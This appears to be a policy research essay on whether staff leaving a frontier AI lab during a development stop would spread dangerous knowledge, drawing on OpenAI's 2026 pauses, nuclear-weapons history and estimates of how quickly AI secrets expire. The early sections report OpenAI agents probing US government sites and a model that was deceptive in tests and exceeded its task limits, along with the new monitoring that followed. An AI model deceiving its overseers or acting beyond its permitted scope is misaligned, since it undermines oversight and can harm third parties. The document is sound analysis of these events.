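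OpenAI reported that the pause required substantial engineering work, delayed frontier research, and led to new monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff can now also interrupt training more easily. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, and the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles the veto discussed earlier, which lets a few worried people halt the work, but it applies to one run at a time, so a mistaken halt causes relatively little disruption.

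OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the slowdown and six days after it restarted its largest run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable it had broadly deployed. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after further incidents involving its agents. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, which was less than a week after news of the pause broke.

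During this second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Cancelling a release does not stop research, and OpenAI planned to put the effort into making its next models safer.

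### Whether a short pause gives anyone a reason to leave

It is not known whether anyone left OpenAI in 2026 because they wanted to go faster. A clear case would be a researcher who resigned over one of the pauses, called it a mistake, and took up the halted work at another company. Even a complete list of resignations would be weak evidence of how staff would respond to a longer stop, because these pauses gave people who disagreed with them very little reason to leave.

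If a researcher had thought the two-week pause was absurd and resigned on its first day to found a company, OpenAI would have resumed training before the new company had rented an office. Anthropic's founders needed about two years to reach the frontier, and Thinking Machines took 17 months to release a model that fell short of it. Moving to an existing rival would have been quicker but still hardly worth the trouble, because two weeks is only about 2% of the time left even for someone who expects their skills to be in demand for just two more years.

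OpenAI's staff still had work to do, although Raemon had feared that a pause would leave staff idle. They had to rebuild the company's research systems, and smaller training runs soon continued under stricter controls. Even an engineer who cared only about making models more capable had good reason to help, because the large runs could not restart until the new security was in place. If the stop were indefinite, that engineer would have no restart to work towards.

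OpenAI's delay in going public may have been a bigger sacrifice for its staff than two weeks without reinforcement learning. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Employees paid partly in shares would have to wait longer to sell them freely. That makes the delay a better test of their patience, though they could still expect their shares to become valuable.

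### Researchers who wanted to slow down

In 2026, public pressure from researchers was mostly for caution. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people had signed by 19 September. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

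The signatories, who asked for a way to slow down all the competing laboratories, included several people who had left one laboratory to build another. Sutskever signed as the head of Safe Superintelligence, Amodei and four of his co-founders signed for Anthropic, and John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Their request is consistent with what Anthropic's founders had long argued, but it also means that supporting slower development does not stop someone from founding a frontier company.

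The signatories who called for "pacing" wanted the option to slow down, and did not ask any company to do so alone. Sutskever commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Schulman hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

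A signatory could therefore oppose their own employer's decision to stop, and even leave to continue the work, without contradicting the statement. A petition signed by nearly everyone would not rule out a split either, since a few dissenters are enough to found a company.

Jacob Coxon went further than the signatories, announcing on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to The Straits Times, he believed no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more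 than 10%.

Coxon's two departures had opposite effects on the spread of knowledge. He moved to Anthropic because he wanted more caution, but the move also gave a second company whatever he had learned about pretraining at the first. When he left the industry, he took his skill out of frontier work altogether. His account of Anthropic also describes reasoning that could lead someone to restart work after a stop. According to The Straits Times, he thought people at the company felt obliged to build the technology themselves, despite its dangers, because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

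### Which way the threat to leave pushes

Researchers still had influence over their employers after 2023 because they could leave, but many were now using it to push for caution. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers challenging executives over safety and regulation. These researchers had pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars and enormous leverage because so few people have their skills. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

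Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policies to the speed at which its technology was advancing. Executives had other reasons to change course, including a public backlash, so it is hard to know how much the researchers achieved. OpenAI's patience was also limited, and it fired three employees on 1 October.

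This complicates the claim that the threat to leave prevents stops. Whether it does depends on what the most valuable staff believe and what they would do if they left. A laboratory whose best researchers fear AI may lose them if it goes too fast, but one that stops may lose researchers who are less afraid, so managers have to consider both groups. Coxon's resignation left a laboratory with one fewer researcher, as a founder's resignation does, but a founder also creates a new competitor.

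### The endorsements of 12 September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. He thought every frontier company should treat the incident as its own. Berkowitz recounts that within nine hours Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

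Amodei set out a three-step plan, and Anthropic committed to taking only one step on its own. It would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check its safety practices. The other two steps were an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Any slowdown under the plan therefore depended on the consent of other companies or governments.

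The endorsements were also convenient for the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the government created a federal regulator, and Berkowitz suggests that volunteering to slow down may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise everyone would know their call was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Two weeks later, President Trump ruled out any help from Washington, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

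### How a lone stop would differ

If all the leading companies slow down together, a researcher who disagrees cannot avoid the slowdown by moving to another of them. Founding a company becomes the main alternative, and a more tempting one, because the established companies would be making little or no progress. If only one laboratory stopped, the same researcher could be training models at a rival within a month. A shared slowdown might therefore produce fewer departures than a lone stop, but a larger proportion of those who left might found new projects.

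Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy an extra year or two for safety research. Berkowitz quotes his warning that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Companies that agree to slow down are limited in the same way by their lead over any spin-off that stays outside the agreement. Anthropic took two years to reach the frontier, which suggests that a one-year slowdown would probably end before a new company could catch up, while a slowdown of two years or more might not. A new company could catch up faster than Anthropic did, because the companies ahead of it would have agreed to slow down.

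OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet made their staff choose between giving up frontier work and leaving. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, the company continued other frontier work, and Altman and his main competitors endorsed slowing development together. Researchers who wanted to keep building more capable models could do so without resigning. If one laboratory stopped indefinitely, those researchers would face that choice while every competitor was still hiring.

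## Nuclear weapons scientists who left and what their knowledge did

Some nuclear scientists faced choices similar to the one an indefinite stop would force on AI researchers, in a field where nobody doubted the danger. Edward Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, which the American government's scientific advisers opposed, and he won a new laboratory to work on it. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience and moved into medicine. Abdul Qadeer Khan took European methods of enriching uranium to Pakistan and later sold them to other countries. None of the three left a project that had stopped, so each case is only a partial test of the fear about the six.

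### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and others wanted the United States to respond with the "Super", a hydrogen bomb, which would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war.

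All eight advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, although the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing it within five years at better than even. They objected mainly that the bomb's power had no inherent limit and that using it would mean slaughtering civilians. The majority wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it, and wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi preferred to invite other nations to join the pledge, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

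The majority also thought it would be better if nobody proved the bomb could work, at least until world opinion changed. The six who left the hypothetical laboratory inevitably took that kind of proof with them.

The committee's recommendation was narrower than a stop to all weapons work. It also wanted more uranium and plutonium and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so weapons scientists would still have had plenty to do. The committee could only advise. The AEC wrote in its report on the Super, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Herbert York, who became the first director of Teller's new laboratory, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had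 been basically correct.

The restraint the advisers wanted therefore never took effect, and Teller did not have to leave Los Alamos to get the work restarted. When he did leave, he was complaining about how Los Alamos was doing the work.

### How Teller got a second laboratory

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much more promising approach to the hydrogen bomb. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition once this work showed that the bomb was possible, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. But Teller still disagreed with the senior staff at Los Alamos about how to run the programme, and concluded that the country needed a second laboratory. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he left and, from November 1951 to the summer of 1952,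 made his case to influential military and political officials. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, apparently believed that Teller was trying to create a competitor.

The AEC did not want a second laboratory, so Teller sought support elsewhere in the government. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published by the laboratory itself, says the AEC's resistance weakened in late 1951, when the Air Force came out in favour. In March 1952 Teller briefed the Secretary of Defense. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) says a physicist from Chicago could not have reached the Secretary on his own, and credits another physicist, David Griggs, with getting him access. Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, offered a site at Livermore, California, where his staff already had a large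 nuclear project under way. Teller later recalled that Lawrence had promised him "every support of himself and his people". OSTI's *Edward Teller*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says Teller's allies "forced" the laboratory "on a reluctant Atomic Energy Commission".

The Livermore laboratory opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 staff and a first-year budget of $600,000. When the Atomic Energy Commission refused to create it, Teller found support from the Air Force and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could press for a different answer, much as a founder turned down by one investor can go to another. But all of these bodies belonged to one government, which owned the uranium and plutonium and paid the salaries. If Truman had accepted the General Advisory Committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and kept to it, Teller would have had no legal way to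 build the bomb in the United States. His success shows that a dispute over restraint can produce a rival institution when the state is willing to pay for it.

Los Alamos, not the new laboratory at Livermore, gave the United States its first hydrogen bomb, testing the first thermonuclear device that autumn while Livermore was still setting up. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts that Livermore's own first test, in March 1953, was so weak that it left the tower standing. Staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep before photographers from Los Alamos could record it, but they were too late. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and no Livermore test succeeded until March 1955.

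Livermore mattered more in the long run. By the end of the 1960s its scientists had designed most of the warheads in the American strategic stockpile. A new project that looks weak for its first three years, as Livermore did, may still become a lasting competitor.

From November 1958 to September 1961 the United States observed a moratorium on nuclear tests, and nobody at Livermore could be certain that testing would resume. Yet the laboratory's staff grew from 3,000 to about 4,000, and its annual budget rose from $55 million to $78 million. Scientists worked on computer models and on a nuclear engine for unmanned aircraft, and the government kept deploying weapons they had already designed. MacKenzie mentions that some senior staff left towards the end of the moratorium, but there was no private company they could join to test bombs.

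### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, joined the wartime project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an essay he wrote some forty years later, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were allies at the time. Late that year, when it became evident that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home.

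The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the dossier, he had arranged to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The agents had included invented conversations whose dates Rotblat could easily disprove, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the way from Washington to New York, and nobody ever found it.

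Rotblat spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of nuclear physics. He also campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He had left knowing about the atomic bomb and early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. Britain began its own bomb project in 1947 and relied on people who had been at Los Alamos, so he could probably have joined it. His knowledge did no harm because he had no wish to use it, although the lost box shows that even someone who leaves with good intentions can put documents at risk.

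The security officers had also suspected the wrong man. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist in the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb while he was still working on it.

In his obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed when that reason disappeared. The answer he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

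These people stayed at Los Alamos out of curiosity, because they could finish the experiment there. After a stop, the same curiosity would be a reason to leave. Rotblat's case is therefore good evidence that a departure can be harmless, but not that departures after a stop would be. He also had what Hirschman would call exit without voice, because he was banned from discussing his reasons and so could not persuade anyone to follow him.

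### What Khan took to Pakistan

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO was a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines concentrate the rarer kind of uranium atom, slightly for power stations or heavily for bombs. Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch information, but Albright, in *Peddling Peril*, describes how his colleagues, who liked him and relied on his expertise, ignored the limits. In late 1974 Khan was assigned to translate documents on advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He could also take documents home for himself and his wife to translate, according to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair.

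India had tested a nuclear device that May, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. The British file contains no sign that he had originally come to spy, but Albright reports that Urenco officials suspected Pakistan had recruited him early. In October 1975, as Dutch suspicions grew, FDO moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December and resigned by letter. FDO replied with a testimonial wishing him luck, "perhaps for the benefit of your country".

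Khan took copied blueprints of Dutch and German centrifuges with him. Laufer traces Pakistan's first model, the P-1, to a German design, while Albright and Arms Control Wonk (2006) trace it to a Dutch one. He also had contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, which may have been as valuable as the blueprints. Pakistan could not make most of the parts itself, and Khan later wrote that without his European contacts the project would have ended at a very early stage. He also brought his own skill as a materials expert for the whole Dutch centrifuge project, and had told a colleague that he knew all its secrets and could build a centrifuge himself.

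Khan continued to get information from his contacts after he left. In January 1976 he asked a former colleague, Frits Veerman, to empty his filing cabinet and give the contents to his wife. Veerman refused, but Khan kept approaching Urenco's staff and contractors. He could still travel to the Netherlands because the seriousness of what he had done did not become known until 1979.

In July 1976, after Khan had quarrelled with Pakistan's atomic energy commission, Bhutto gave him his own laboratory. The laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left FDO, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons.

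According to Laufer's chronology, Khan's network then began selling centrifuge parts, supplying Iran from about 1989 and Libya from 1997, and probably helped North Korea as well. Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million. The trade collapsed after authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

The machines outlasted the network. Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, is the Pakistani P-1 under another name, according to Georgia Tech. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) counted 7,260 IR-1s and thousands of newer machines based on Pakistan's second model enriching uranium in May 2025, almost fifty years after Khan left the Netherlands. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants the next month. Those attacks and further strikes between February and April 2026 destroyed most of the country's nuclear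 assets, according to Stricker and Dubowitz's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*. But Iran Watch calls what Iranian engineers learned from building centrifuges "an acquisition of knowledge that cannot be reversed".

Khan left to help his country get a bomb, at a time when Urenco was trying to expand, so his case is not evidence about whether a stop makes people leave. It is strong evidence that one person's knowledge can stay dangerous for decades. AI secrets may lose their value much faster than centrifuge designs, though. A centrifuge design from the 1970s is still dangerous after better ones exist, because the weapon-grade uranium it produces is as dangerous as any other.

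### Copying the American bomb

Khan had papers, contacts and skill, so his case cannot show how much each contributed. Two early attempts to copy the American atomic bomb make it easier to tell the effects of the three apart. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses these and other programmes to study how far written information is enough to build a bomb. A later version of the article is in *Knowing Machines*.

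The Soviet team had Fuchs's detailed description of the American bomb but nobody who had worked on it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, because his scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans.

Britain had the opposite problem. More than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos, but American law ended the collaboration in 1946 and they had to leave their written records behind. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. The early plan was for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons, but by 1952 more than 1,000 were working on weapons alone.

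| Programme | What it started with | Start to first successful test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | 1942 to 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description, but no experienced people | 1945 to 1949 |
| Britain | More than twenty people from Los Alamos and a manual written from memory | 1947 to 1952 |
| Livermore | Access to Los Alamos's documents, but few experienced designers | 1952 to 1955 |
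| France | No known design to copy | 1955 to 1960 |
| China | Some notes that Soviet advisers had shredded but left legible | About 1955 to 1964 |

The British scientists are the closest match for the six, who also leave honestly and take only what they remember. Their memories may have been worth more than the dates suggest. France took about as long as Britain without any designers from Los Alamos, but Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. Every country in the table also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which may have taken longer than designing the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore warn that the dates cannot show how long the design work alone would take. Livermore could draw on the American stockpile, but its dates are also hard to interpret, because it failed partly as a result of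 choosing not to copy what Los Alamos had done.

### Whether a country can forget how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw the hopeful conclusion from these struggles that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented", in an important but qualified sense. Tacit knowledge can't be copied like a document. It passes from person to person, and people who never worked with an expert have to create it again. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skill would be lost when they died, and a country that wanted nuclear weapons back would have to repeat much of the original work.

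That original work was harder than the people who did it had expected. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because most of the difficulties had turned out to be practical.

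MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed dozens of current and retired staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, who said that a new designer needs five years to become useful and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The designers' computer programs had up to a million lines but still left out important physics, so someone had to judge when to trust the results. One designer tried to explain this judgement in a secret textbook but could not.

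This evidence shows that the skill is hard to acquire, but not that it decays. The best evidence of decay comes from the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Retired designers remembered their colleagues trusting the computer programs more and more as experienced people left, until they began "to lose touch with reality". A test after the moratorium showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. Three years without tests made designers overconfident, but nobody forgot how to build a bomb. No country has gone without practice long enough to show whether designers would eventually forget.

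If skill does fade in this way, the 194 researchers who observe the stop would slowly lose their feel for large training runs, while the six who left would keep theirs by practising every day. After several years, the new company might know more about training dangerous models than the laboratory that stopped. A stop that everyone observed would be much safer, because even a researcher who broke away later would start out of practice.

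### Objections to "uninvention"

Many of the designers had a reason to exaggerate how much their experience mattered, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important. A harder objection is that most of the interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons, which leave little margin for error, while simple, heavy bombs tolerate more. Outside the United States, every country's first test also seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if designers could learn only from long experience of testing.

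In the 1960s Livermore tested how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon using only public information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this test, the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons designed one from unclassified sources. But they did not have to produce the materials or build the bomb, the steps where the British and Soviet teams had most of their trouble.

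Later programmes could also buy computers and machine tools that the first ones lacked. Iraq bought a lot of this equipment before the Gulf War of 1991 but still had no bomb when inspectors arrived. The inspectors found that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. Besides lacking tacit knowledge, Iraq had a harder route to fissile material because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

Some knowledge will not fade. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons work, and nuclear power stations train people in several of the skills that a weapons programme needs. *Knowing Machines* accepts both points and therefore concludes only that lost skill would slow a country down, perhaps long enough for others to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of disarmament, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions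 that support the weapons.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

**Scarce materials.** Knowing how to build a bomb was useless without uranium or plutonium, and producing these took an industry. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists processing plants, a test site and institutions able to manage large construction projects among the requirements. Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce too, but a company can rent them. Getting chips would therefore be expensive for the six, while a nuclear physicist with equivalent knowledge would find it nearly impossible to get uranium or plutonium.

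Teller could turn only to other parts of his own government, and Khan needed a prime minister's support. AI founders can choose among many private investors. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars from such investors before it had a product. A government could try to block this funding, but at present founders don't need its permission as Teller did.

Thinking Machines started with about 30 researchers and engineers, compared with 123 people at Livermore and thousands at wartime Los Alamos. The comparison is partly misleading because it leaves out the many people at chip factories and data centres whose work an AI company pays for. Still, far fewer people must agree to leave together in AI than in nuclear weapons work.

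**Ease of copying.** American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still took several years to master a crucial part of it. A copy of a model's weights, by contrast, performs exactly as the original does on suitable computers. The need for tacit knowledge, which slowed every attempt to copy the bomb, therefore gives a laboratory little protection once somebody has its weights. It gives more protection against outsiders who want to train the next model, but it would hardly slow the six, who already have that knowledge.

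## How long knowledge taken from an AI laboratory stays dangerous

Khan's centrifuge designs stayed useful for decades, whereas a secret about training AI may matter for less than a year. How much a departing researcher adds to the danger depends on who else has the knowledge. If rival companies already train their models the same way, the six add little danger by remembering how. A secret stops adding to the danger when other people discover it or find something equally good. That tends to happen quickly while companies are racing, but it would happen much more slowly during a general stop, in which every frontier developer halts, and meanwhile the chips needed to use the secret would keep getting cheaper.

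### What each kind of knowledge is good for

A researcher may leave with a model's weights, its code, its training recipe (the data, methods and settings used to train the model), a memory of what failed, or just the knowledge that a method works.

| Knowledge | How it leaves | What else a new team needs | How long it keeps its value in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | As a stolen file | Computers to run the model | Three to ten months |
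| Code | As a stolen file, or partly from memory | Similar computers and engineers to adapt it | Probably months |
| Training recipe | Mostly from memory | Data, engineers and many chips | Roughly six to 18 months |
| Negative results | From memory | A project that might repeat the mistakes | Until the field moves to other methods |
| Fact that a method works | From memory, or in a public announcement | Everything else | Until somebody announces it |

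The ranges for weights and recipes are estimates based on the measurements below. The other entries are guesses, because nobody has tracked how quickly code or negative results go out of date.

Weights are the easiest of these to use. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But weights reveal little about how the laboratory made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A laboratory can therefore keep its training recipe secret long after the model's weights are public.

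A valuable part of a recipe may fit in one sentence. The scaling results that Amodei's group at OpenAI published in January 2020 included a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule gave too little weight to data, and in 2022 other researchers showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this correction reduced the computing power needed for a typical notable model of 2023 by a factor of 3.7. A company still following the old rule would have wasted nearly three-quarters of its training budget, although it is unclear how many companies followed it.

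Negative results can be just as expensive to obtain, because small experiments may mislead. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some improvements look modest on small models and become valuable only on large ones. If others look valuable on small models but help little on large ones, an outsider may have to pay for a large run to learn what the six already know.

### How quickly secrets expire in a race

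Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the gains over the same period from individual improvements and got 2.1-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used a different method, found gains of four- to eightfold a year, but its uncertainty ranges run from no gain to tenfold.

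Suppose the six know tricks that let them train a model with a third of the computing power that outsiders need. If outsiders' methods become 2.1 times as efficient each year, outsiders will match the six in about 18 months. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, it takes 13 months, and if it grows eightfold, it takes about six months.

The six would lose their advantage sooner if their tricks overlapped with what outsiders discovered in the meantime, and improvements often do overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

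The cost of using AI is falling faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

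Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes the premium. Some of the decline therefore reflects shrinking profits, and none of it directly measures what it would cost a new team to train a model. Estimates of the decline also vary enormously with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

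Stolen weights lose some of their advantage as comparable models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that continues, in about a year an open model on a home computer will match a frontier model stolen today.

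The most direct evidence on how soon outsiders catch up is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI and Mozilla found lags of about four months, but *How far behind are open models?* found longer ones on tests whose questions are not public.

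| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open and closed models on 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Scores on a general index of capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task that a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

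The difference between public and private test results may mean that some developers prepare their models for questions they have already seen, so the longer lags are probably more accurate. Even those may be shorter than the time a departing researcher's secrets stay dangerous because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The six would know about those models.

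However, nobody can carry all of the laboratory's lead away in their head. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may come to dominate in an area where they can train models directly on feedback from users, and the six would no longer have those users.

A developer whose open model matches a closed one also hasn't necessarily found the same secret. It may have reached the same capability another way, or trained its model on the closed model's answers. This hardly matters for judging how much the six add to the danger in a race, because the capability is available to everyone either way. It matters more after a stop, when a new team would need to know how to build the next model.

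### The cryptographic methods withheld in December 2026

Knowledge can expire even if nobody else discovers it, as a different kind of secret shows. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. 吕 (2026) reports that both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the dates of discovery. A small number of people now know the methods, and any of them could resign.

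Rivals might find the weaknesses too, since two companies already have. The announcement makes this easier by confirming that the weaknesses exist and that they are not in the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. If the companies had published the dates of their discoveries, the interval between them would have been a rare direct measurement of how long such a secret lasts.

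The defence is to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Once everyone has switched, a former employee who knows the methods will have few live systems left to attack. If the weaknesses affect encryption, messages already recorded could remain exposed. No comparable replacement would make a training recipe for a dangerous AI system harmless.

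### What changes when everyone stops

If only one laboratory stops, its rivals continue to make discoveries and its secrets expire as before. A general stop largely ends that process.

Suppose any one company would take two years on average to discover a certain trick, with the same chance of success each month. If five companies searched independently, the first would find it in about five months on average. If a general stop left only one small group searching, at a tenth of a company's pace, the average wait would be 20 years.

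Some lessons might not be rediscovered at all during a stop. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on computing power make it harder both to discover and to use improvements that help only at large scale. A stop would forbid the large runs needed to find them, so the staff who saw the last ones would be almost the only people who knew the results. Their practical skill might fade over several years, as bomb designers' skill seemed to during the test moratorium, but written recipes would remain usable.

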